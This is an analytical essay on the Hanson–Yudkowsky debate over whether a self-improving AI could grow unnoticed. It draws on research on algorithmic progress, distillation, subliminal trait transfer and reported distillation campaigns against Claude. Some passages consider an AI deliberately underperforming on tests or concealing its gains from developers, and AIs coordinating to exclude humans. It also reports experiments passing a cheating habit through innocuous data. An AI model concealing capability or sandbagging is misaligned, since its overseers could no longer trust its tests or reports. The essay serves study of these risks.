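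The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each improvement takes to lead to the next. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.2 more (k = 1.2), the rate of improvement doubles in just under four generations. That would take almost four months if each generation took a month, but less than four hours if each took an hour. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would complete a year of thought in about 31 seconds. Developers who checked on it once a day would miss about 2,700 years of its thinking between checks.

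The plutonium example shows that people can run out of time to act, but not that they would be unable to see what was happening. Instruments can register a surge of neutrons that nobody is quick enough to stop. Fast growth goes unnoticed only if it ends before anyone looks. A FOOM lasting a few hours might end that soon, but developers who checked daily would have more than 700 chances to notice one lasting two years. Yudkowsky could therefore use the example to argue that a fast FOOM would come without warning. For a slow one to surprise the world, he needed people to keep it secret, and he needed a further reason why its developers would not notice it themselves.

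Developers might also see k approaching 1 if they kept count of how many more discoveries each discovery led to. Yudkowsky doubted that the approach would be so orderly. He thought that an AI already improving itself slowly might cross the threshold just by obtaining much more computing power, just as adding uranium can make a pile critical. He also expected a jump when the AI became able to do AI research as people do. If k moved from 0.8 to 1.2 in one step, past measurements would give little warning. However, whoever supplied the extra computing power could still notice that it was gone.

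Hanson himself described brain emulation as a technology that might arrive without a visible halfway stage. At Jane Street, he said that it came closer to Yudkowsky's concerns than other routes did. An emulation that is almost right does not work at all, but one that is right works as well as a person. He compared this to a radio signal from aliens, which is noise until someone finds the code and can suddenly read everything in it.

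How much warning outsiders would get depends on which part of the technology comes last. If brain scanning were the last obstacle, Hanson expected a large consortium to form and pay for the final scan, which would be hard to miss. If the last obstacle were modelling how brain cells behave, nobody could be sure when a team would finish. The team itself would know at once, since its em would start to work, but the rest of the world could be taken by surprise.

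### Testing on the way up

Hanson thought developers had strong reasons to check what they were making. On 5 December he wrote that if every project took the danger seriously, each would isolate its AI, test its values, and develop it slowly enough to keep track of it. He was most afraid of projects whose leaders misjudged the risk and overestimated their control. Two days later he added that developers might have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm, and that insurers who feared large claims would also want tests.

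Yudkowsky answered that testing was no solution because the context was "not i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). A test can predict later behaviour if the later situations resemble those in the test, but an AI that is weak and closely watched is in a very different situation from one that is far more capable than its makers. Hanson asked why testing and monitoring an AI through near-human levels, with pauses where necessary, would reveal nothing useful about its later values. The exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint ends there.

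The disagreement was about values, whereas hidden growth is about ability, which is easier to test. Developers can check whether an AI has become more able by comparing today's test results with last month's, but to know its future values they have to predict its behaviour in conditions they cannot create. Even if Yudkowsky is right that tests are weak evidence of an AI's future values, the same tests could still show that it is growing. They would fail if they measured the wrong abilities, or if the AI deliberately performed below its best.

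Hanson still argued for testing fifteen years later. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he estimated from past trends that the next transition to faster growth would last about a decade. He considered that plenty of time for the usual tests of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems, meaning mismatches between what an AI does and what its developers intend.

The decade is an estimate for a whole economy. Someone who expects one project to grow far faster than the rest of the economy has no reason to accept that estimate, since that project's rise could take a small fraction of the time. Hanson's argument shows that developers would probably have long enough to test their systems if growth is shared, but it cannot show that growth will be shared.

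How well testing would work depends heavily on how long the growth takes. Suppose that each monthly check has an independent 30% chance of detecting unexpected growth. Growth that lasts two years would then have about a one in 5,000 chance of escaping notice, but a FOOM of two weeks would face at most one check and would escape at least 70% of the time. The benefit of repeated checks depends on their independence, since twenty-four checks that all leave out the same ability are no better than one.

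In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson gave a fuller list of what would have to go wrong, and put the chance of the feared outcome at much less than 1%. He argued that it is rare for a technology to advance in very large steps, for one to improve abilities across the board, or for a powerful one to stay secret within a single project for long, and that all three together must be rarer still. He also doubted that capable AIs naturally become agents with their own goals, or that their values usually change radically as they grow. He thought it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor a powerful and very profitable AI would fail to notice such changes.

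Hanson thus counted secrecy within a project and ignorance among its owners as separate unlikely events. That describes the risk better than his summary of 2008, in which the AI was "unnoticed". But the rare features he listed are not independent. He had said at Jane Street that if only one insight matters, one team is more likely to have it while the others do not. If each of his three rare features occurred, say, one time in ten, and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But if a technology with the other two features stayed secret half the time, the chance would rise fivefold to one in 200, which would still fit his estimate of less than 1%.

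The last item on his list also applies only to owners who test heavily. They will probably test most carefully for what their customers pay for and for failures they already know about. The changes Hanson had in mind were changes in values, the kind Yudkowsky thought testing was least able to find.

### Four cases

Growth can come from one project or from a whole economy, and it can be hidden from the world or from the developers. Each of the four combinations needs a different explanation.

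| Where most improvement comes from | Hidden from | How it could stay hidden | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | The world | Staff keep the secret and buy what they need without attracting attention. | Large purchases, departing employees, insurers who ask for tests. |
| One project | The developers | Nobody can read all the changes, and the AI either conceals its gains or finishes before anyone checks. | Repeated tests, computing accounts, complaints from people whose machines it uses. |
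| An economy | The world | A project uses everyone's improvements but does not say what it has achieved with them. | Rivals who use the same improvements and can guess at the result. |
| An economy | The developers | AIs trade improvements with one another faster than people can follow, or in forms they cannot read. | Records of trades, sudden gains in output. |

Local growth can happen in public, as it did when Engelbart's team demonstrated its tools. The example is limited, since the team improved slowly and wanted an audience, but it shows that the people in charge of a local project can choose whether to let others see it. A local project has no partners or suppliers who might reveal it, but its staff, who know the most, still could.

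The link between local growth and developers being unaware of it is even weaker, because their awareness depends on how much of the work is automated rather than how much is done in-house. A project in which people made every discovery could be completely local, and its developers would still know about all of its progress.

Growth based on shared improvements can be hidden too. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that he expected the first real AI to be a one-of-a-kind prototype that might still use many published insights and even published software. Suppose such a project relies on a hundred important improvements, ninety public and ten its own. If all count equally, its in-house share is 0.1, so most of its progress comes from the economy. Outsiders know the ninety, but they may badly underestimate what the project can do if the other ten make the ninety work much better together.

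An entire economy growing in secret is harder to picture. Yudkowsky said he knew of no industry in which a few firms traded research with one another and kept it from everyone else. As far as he could tell, research was either published or proprietary. Hanson replied that firms in places like Silicon Valley do share more with their neighbours than with the rest of the world, but he was describing leaks within a well-known region. A single project that quietly learns from others is a more likely exception than a secret community of projects.

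### When AIs trade with one another

Yudkowsky also questioned whether economy-wide growth would be safe for humans. On 3 December he wrote that even if Hanson was right and many different AIs could share knowledge, code and insights, humans would not be "out of the woods", because the AIs could leave them behind together.

His reason was that people could not take part in the exchange. He thought AIs with different designs would find it hard to share improvements, that adapting those improvements to ems would be far harder, and that applying them to living brains would be essentially impossible. A human brain has no documentation, and nobody designed it to accept upgrades. He compared humanity to a country that can neither receive investment nor adopt new technology.

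The AIs would also have little reason to explain themselves. Yudkowsky accepted David Ricardo's theorem that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But he pointed out that training a worker and checking their work can cost more than the work is worth. He thought that no AI running at computer speed would spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a person who would barely grasp it and would then answer slowly and probably wrongly.

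Outsiders learn about a project by trading with it. If AIs were both the customers and the suppliers, they would gain that information and people would not. An AI's owner might know that it had bought an improvement from another AI without knowing what the improvement did.

People would still notice the economy's overall growth. If it doubled every month, at the slower end of Hanson's range for the next era, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. It would be much harder to tell which systems were responsible or how capable any one of them had become. Hanson had written in *Dreams of Autarky* that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for human in conversation. In that case, observers waiting for one program to reach the human level would miss the more important change.

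In the comments on Hanson's post of 7 December, Yudkowsky said that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of one another than that they will not collectively zoom ahead of humans. He thought they could easily agree to exclude slow and defenceless humans from the system. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not want to threaten those institutions. He thought it would be far from easy for AIs to coordinate against humans while keeping those institutions intact.

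Hanson's answer was about whether AIs would turn on people, but it also has implications for how much of the AIs' activity people could see. Property rights depend on records of who owns what, and contracts usually leave evidence of what the parties agreed. If AIs used the same courts, banks and registries as people, people could inspect the traces of the AIs' larger dealings. This would be a real advantage over a single project that did everything internally and didn't need to record transfers between its parts.

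The advantage depends on who keeps the records and whether anyone can understand them. Investigators might learn from a registry that one company's AI had sold another some software for a large sum. They would then know where to look, but not what the software did. If such sales took place thousands of times a second, investigators would need other AIs to find the important ones, and those AIs might be improving through the same trades.

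## Few deep insights or a mass of accumulated knowledge

On 7 December 2008 Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He traced it to the narrower question of how powerful architecture is in AI, and how many architectural insights people can find and how quickly. Yudkowsky recalls wondering on a walk that same day how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Four days later, in a list of his positions, he answered that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight.

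Whether progress comes from a few deep insights or many small refinements affects whether one project can pull ahead alone, because large discoveries are spread less evenly among projects. Suppose a system can become about 21,000 times as efficient, through either ten insights that each multiply its efficiency by 2.7 or a thousand refinements worth 1% each. A hundred equally good projects search for these improvements and keep their findings secret. If there are ten insights, at least ninety projects find nothing, and any project that finds one becomes 2.7 times as efficient as those ninety. If there are a thousand refinements, each project finds about ten, and the luckiest would typically be less than 10% ahead of the average. An insight into how to learn also helps with every subject, whereas a fact about chemistry helps mostly with chemistry.

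Yudkowsky pointed out that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon they will be found and how many people it will take. AI might rest on a few deep ideas that only a worldwide research community could discover. Yudkowsky would then be right about architecture, but Hanson could still be right about locality.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the human brain. He wrote that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human one, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human, so a modest change in design must have mattered enormously. He also thought that human thinking had obvious flaws, and that removing the wasted effort from scientific thought would make it at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. In AI research he saw endless variations on a few old architectural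 ideas, in systems "starved for content" that academics had little incentive to supply.

### A Go program without human teachers

An early test came from Go, a board game that people have studied for centuries. In October 2017 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that had beaten leading professionals. The earlier program had first trained on games between human experts, while AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games.

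AlphaGo Zero used one neural network to propose moves. A search procedure then tried out possible continuations and usually found better moves. The network learned to propose what the search had found, which made the next search stronger, and the program repeated this over a huge number of games against itself. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program ran on four of Google's specialised chips, passed the best human players after three days, and became the strongest version so far.

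Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to be a barrier to rapid gains, but the program did without centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. Hanson had also expected a laboratory to need many components from other firms, but AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors. In two years, Go programs had advanced from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

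The second point needs qualifying because, as Yudkowsky himself noted, DeepMind used existing ideas, such as a known way of building very deep networks. He also noted that other groups might be unable to copy the program because they lacked Google's chips. DeepMind's in-house share was therefore well below 1, even though it alone had put the parts together.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools could be powerful. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, predicts many things better than people do. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. But most useful software combines these tools in complicated ways, and he thought that architecture matters much less in such software than a great deal of detail. For him, the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across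 a range of tasks as broad as the economy. In *How Different AGI Software*, another post prompted by progress in Go, he accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance in one product, but thought such advances were rare.

Go is also an unusually favourable case for a closed system. A short program can determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can generate as many accurate practice games as it has time for. A chemist, by contrast, has to run the reaction, and a trial of a drug that takes a year to work lasts at least a year, however fast the analyst thinks. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can do without human knowledge when it can produce all its own evidence. Such a system would also be easier to hide, since it would not have to collect data from anyone.

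Yudkowsky anticipated the objection. Go may be a closed system, he wrote, but people still took centuries to learn to play it well. Anyone who relied on the difference would have to assume that even a very fast thinker would find many facts about the world hard to learn, and that an AI could not quickly absorb the ones people already know. The drug trial supports the first assumption. The second looks much weaker now, because language models absorb what people have written down.

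In the discussion that followed Hanson's reply, a reader who leaned towards his view named two findings that would change his mind. One was a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform. The other was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

### A simple design and a library of human writing

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, to improve its predictions. Most of these models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It compares all the words in a passage with one another.

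Language models offer some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later and is vastly more capable. DeepSeek-V3 tracks word order differently and uses only some of its parts for each word, but Ho did not think the two designs looked very different. That similarity seems to support Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few deep insights. However, most of the complexity is in the weights, which come from the training text, and Hanson could fairly call them content. But they are not modular, as his picture of traded content would require, because nobody can take the chemistry out of one model and plug it into another.

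Hanson was right that a successful AI would have to inherit a great deal from humanity. Developers trained GPT-2 on about nine billion tokens, or word fragments, from web pages. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 150 years to read them all, and later models were trained on far more. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a well-designed mind should need less data and less computing than a human, and language models fit that expectation poorly on this point. The amount companies spend on data also fits Hanson's view. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and training environments, and that Surge AI, a firm that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

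Yudkowsky was right that one general system could learn many subjects. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, and its developers did not have to assemble it from specialist programs or give it a hand-built store of facts like Cyc. In a 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky said that a small group of programmer-teachers, "and later a huge pool of e-data", would be enough to teach an AI. That describes where a language model's knowledge comes from better than Hanson's picture of a community of developers exchanging ready-made modules.

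But the deep insight Yudkowsky expected is hard to find in this history. In 2008 he mocked the idea of buying as much computing power as a human brain has and running the best available neural network on it, comparing this to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". He said such plans let people believe they could build an AI without understanding intelligence. Developers now build very capable systems by a method much closer to the one he mocked than to the theory he hoped for, and they still understand little of how those systems reach their answers.

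Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of this. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needed and how quickly these systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine one reaching or passing the human level without any of the self-improvement he had once thought necessary, and staying there for some time before a FOOM began.

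In his 2021 statement, Yudkowsky concedes more about locality than about speed. In his 2008 account, an AI makes fast gains by rewriting itself on hardware it already has. The gains he described in 2021 came largely from people buying more chips and collecting more text. Such progress can be fast, but an AI project that relies on it depends on its suppliers throughout.

### Dividing up the gains

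Researchers can test the two views more directly by measuring algorithmic progress, usually defined as the fall in the computing needed to train a system to a given level of performance. Early measurements favoured Hanson. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 survey of fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and that the improvements tended to be incremental, forming fairly smooth curves. She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, partly because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

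Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for the overall trend in recent AI. A single test is of little use for this because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and placed models and tests on one scale. In their equation, a model's score depends on its capability minus the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

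The best models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a test with the same slope as the researchers' reference test, that gain would raise a score of 50% to about 63%. The trend was close to a straight line, and their estimate of algorithmic progress was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

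A straight line need not reflect many small improvements, because one large improvement can also produce a smooth trend if its benefit grows as developers add computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate, by Ho and others, that algorithms for training language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much computing power each one saved.

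Small-scale experiments accounted for very little of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than half. Those tested in combination made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. This overlap counts against any argument that assumes each new insight will multiply the value of all the earlier ones.

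The results changed when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at several sizes. Before the transformer, a common design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the amount of computing that developers of notable models used in 2023.

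| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are based on logarithms, so a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold one. By this measure, a single change of architecture accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But Hanson thought a takeover would need a far denser series of insights than two large changes in eleven years.

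The transformer would also have helped a small, isolated project much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, a tiny amount of computing by current standards, algorithmic progress over the decade could be as little as twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware. They add that researchers may not recognise an important idea until they try it at large scale. A team in a basement could therefore make the decisive discovery and dismiss it as a modest improvement.

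These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 estimate assumes 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 100,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. That check cannot show whether the curves keep their shape at sizes nobody tested. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times their total, and they suggest the difference might come from better data or from many small innovations they did not test.

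In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge favors better data as the main explanation for algorithmic progress. He compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He writes that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody tests for this knowledge.

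Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by experiment. They trained small models on different combinations of model designs and collections of training text published from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. They then judged the models by ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

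This appears to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but each team left out what the other found most important. Patel and Han's oldest model was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison begins after the largest architectural change. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different collections of text. Together, their results are consistent with one big architectural advance followed by years in which most gains came from choosing better text, though neither experiment was large enough to establish this for the biggest models.

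Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their measure would miss. Their separate totals also overlap, since multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the newest design and newest data together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same kind of shortfall when they combined innovations.

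Better data does not fit neatly into Hanson's idea of content either. Most of the improvement that Patel and Han measured came from better filtering of the same public web crawl, for example by training a program to predict which pages would help a model. One small team can write such a filter, even though millions of people wrote the pages. A project could keep its filter secret and gain from everyone else's writing without giving anything back.

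The overall rate of progress remains very uncertain, with estimates in Epoch AI's review ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He thought both data and the scale-dependent changes mattered. He also noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by those changes.

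If the best algorithms work well only at large scale, a project that improves its own software on fixed hardware will eventually stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in an appendix. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of computing used for training. Capability is A × T in the usual model, but in the extreme model it is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100 in the usual model but only by ten in the other. In the extreme model, improvements beyond A = 100 have no effect until the project gets more chips.

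The same appendix offers another interpretation of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were adding computing power so quickly. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might have looked for different improvements and found them. Evidence from the past eleven years cannot rule this out, since nobody ran a large research effort under that constraint.

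### The brain as a compact design

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), a physicist who studies the brain to make advanced AI safe, defends a picture that was common a decade or two ago, in which a small team suddenly builds something far beyond human ability with very little computing power. He still expects something close to this, though he acknowledges that most safety researchers now think it extremely unlikely or already disproved.

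In his view, language models do not refute it. Shapira's summary of his position, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, is that language models will stop improving before they become truly dangerous, and that the threat will come from systems that learn more like brains do. If so, the enormous cost of today's models comes from one method and does not show what intelligence itself requires.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning system that starts with almost no knowledge. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with that same design. If he is right about the cortex, this would be the first of the two findings that the reader in the AlphaGo Zero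 discussion asked for, though neuroscientists have not reached the consensus that reader wanted.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant. People who think in terms of language models imagine that an AI would learn to run one through a development project, in which engineers collect emails and files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice. No human owner learns the job that way. Byrnes expects a future AI to work out what to do as a capable person would, without anyone supplying the mass of specialised content that Hanson thought essential. He guesses that a single gaming graphics processor could run such a system at human speed, and even train it from scratch.

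Readers of his post raised several objections. One noted that several alternatives to the transformer now perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale rather than design. Another answered that the designs might share a limit because they all take the same general approach. A third questioned whether language models can only imitate what people already know, since developers now also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This last objection is stronger now, because Patel and Han attribute much of the past two years' progress to this kind of training.

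The most damaging reply to Byrnes came from a reader who argued that people would have incomplete versions of a powerful new design before a complete one. An incomplete version would probably still be useful, perhaps combined with a language model, and its success would attract rivals and money before the final step. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, though he lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. For the breakthrough to be sudden, his scenario needs a design that does almost nothing of value until it is nearly finished. Gundlach and colleagues' work gives this some support, because it suggests that an important design can look unimpressive at small scale. But such a design would also need far more computing than one graphics processor to show what it can do.

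A reader also estimated, very roughly, that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A powerful gaming processor, at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take 95 years to do the same. To train from scratch in one year on one such processor, Byrnes's design would have to learn with about a hundredth of that computing. A small team would not be limited to one processor, however. The reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 to rent and might cost $30,000 five years later, and a cloud company would have little reason to question an order of that size.

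## Do improvements stay inside one project or spread?

A project that makes a large discovery stays ahead only while others can't copy the discovery or buy its results. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would seldom import what other AIs had learned, because their designs differed too much. In an example that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, so what each later learns about apples is "effectively written in a different language". Yudkowsky thought that even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange such knowledge directly. He expected most developers to find it easier to give a new program standard examples and let it relearn, especially as computing got cheaper.

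His one exception was that if the same programmers had built many AIs on the same architecture, those AIs might, with a fair amount of work, be able to pass on what they had learned.

### Published weights and distillation

Today the simplest way to import learned content is to download it. A trained network's knowledge is in its weights, which some companies publish as files that anyone can run and train further. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) started from a published model in Alibaba's Qwen family. It correctly counted a given letter in a string of words 27.3% of the time, and 97.6% of the time after they trained it on 39,600 worked examples. They had to pay only for this extra training, since Alibaba had already paid to develop the model's other abilities.

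Incompatible designs are no obstacle here because the content comes with its design. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to a developer who wants to move only part of one network into a different one.

Developers can also use distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They can train the student on the teacher's text or, if they run the teacher themselves, also on the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

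Distillation is partly what Yudkowsky expected, since the student model learns from examples itself. But the examples now include a more capable system's answers and reasoning, which saves the student's developers much of the work of producing them. The teacher and student can also have different designs, because ordinary text serves as the shared language he thought AIs would lack.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

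A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that no reader would find in the training text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed this, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and train a student on the rest, without telling it about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

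The effect depended on how closely the models were related. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the original experiments a preference for owls passed between models built from the same base model (the network before its final training), but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues tested three animals in both directions between Qwen and another model family, OLMo, and concluded that nothing transferred. A Qwen student whose OLMo teacher preferred tigers named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

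Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. A change that makes a teacher network prefer cats also slightly alters the numbers it produces. If a student network starts with the same weights as the teacher, learning to produce those numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so it picks up the preference too. An unrelated network would learn to produce the same numbers through a different change in its weights.

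Skills can pass this way too, not just simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues had their letter-counting teacher answer 11,000 unrelated requests, then trained a copy of the original Qwen model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and a different training setup raised it to 59.8%. The same kind of training did not improve Nemotron, a model from the chip designer Nvidia, which scored 9.8% before and 9.5% after. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, because training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

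They also taught a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such requests, and never for requests with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, a teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

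In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues trained students on the numbers alone, they needed 50 times as many lists to pass on the French habit, which then appeared in at most 17% of the relevant replies. This makes the hidden channel less useful to a competitor, who can usually buy only a model's text.

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two don't share ancestry. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students did, with a typical gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two came from different families, 14% did, with a typical gain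 of 2.5 points. The models were tiny by current standards, so these figures may not hold for large ones.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instruction it had seen in training, but in 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA's role in the effect remains disputed.

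Yudkowsky was therefore wrong that different designs would keep AIs from importing one another's knowledge, at least when that knowledge can be put into words. He was closer to right about anything not expressed in words, which transfers easily only between closely related AIs, much as his exception suggested.

For secrecy, this means that a trait could most easily spread unnoticed inside a single project. A laboratory that develops several models from one base, and trains some on the output of others, is distilling between related models. It could pass on an unnoticed habit through data that its staff had checked and found harmless. Nobody has shown that this matters in commercial training, and Dubiński and colleagues present their results only as proof that it is possible. Developers also have ways to look for such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method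 that identifies them from changes in the student's weights, without the data that caused those changes.

### Copying without permission

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access limits. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

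The numbers had grown quickly by September, when Anthropic published new ones in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba then used these records to train three versions of Qwen.

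If the average exchange contained a thousand tokens, 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens. That is about 17 times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but only a small part of the trillions of tokens used to train a large model today. Its value would come from its quality, since a more capable model would have written all of it.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research new model designs. If so, Alibaba was getting outside help with making improvements as well as the improvements themselves. Yudkowsky had expected such help to be a self-improving system's main advantage and to stay inside that system.

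Three American government security agencies made similar accusations in September, saying that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy. China rejected the claims as unfounded and said that distillation is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

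All these figures come from the accused companies' competitors or from a government that wants to limit China's progress. They cover what the laboratories took, which is much easier to measure than what their models learned from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

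Content also flows from China to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data for its own model, Inkling. Some developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with leading models, so a company that blocked every suspicious account would still lose content through legitimate customers who sell theirs.

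Hanson expected dependence on others to make a project more visible, and MiniMax's use of Claude fits that expectation. It let Anthropic learn something about an unreleased model. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

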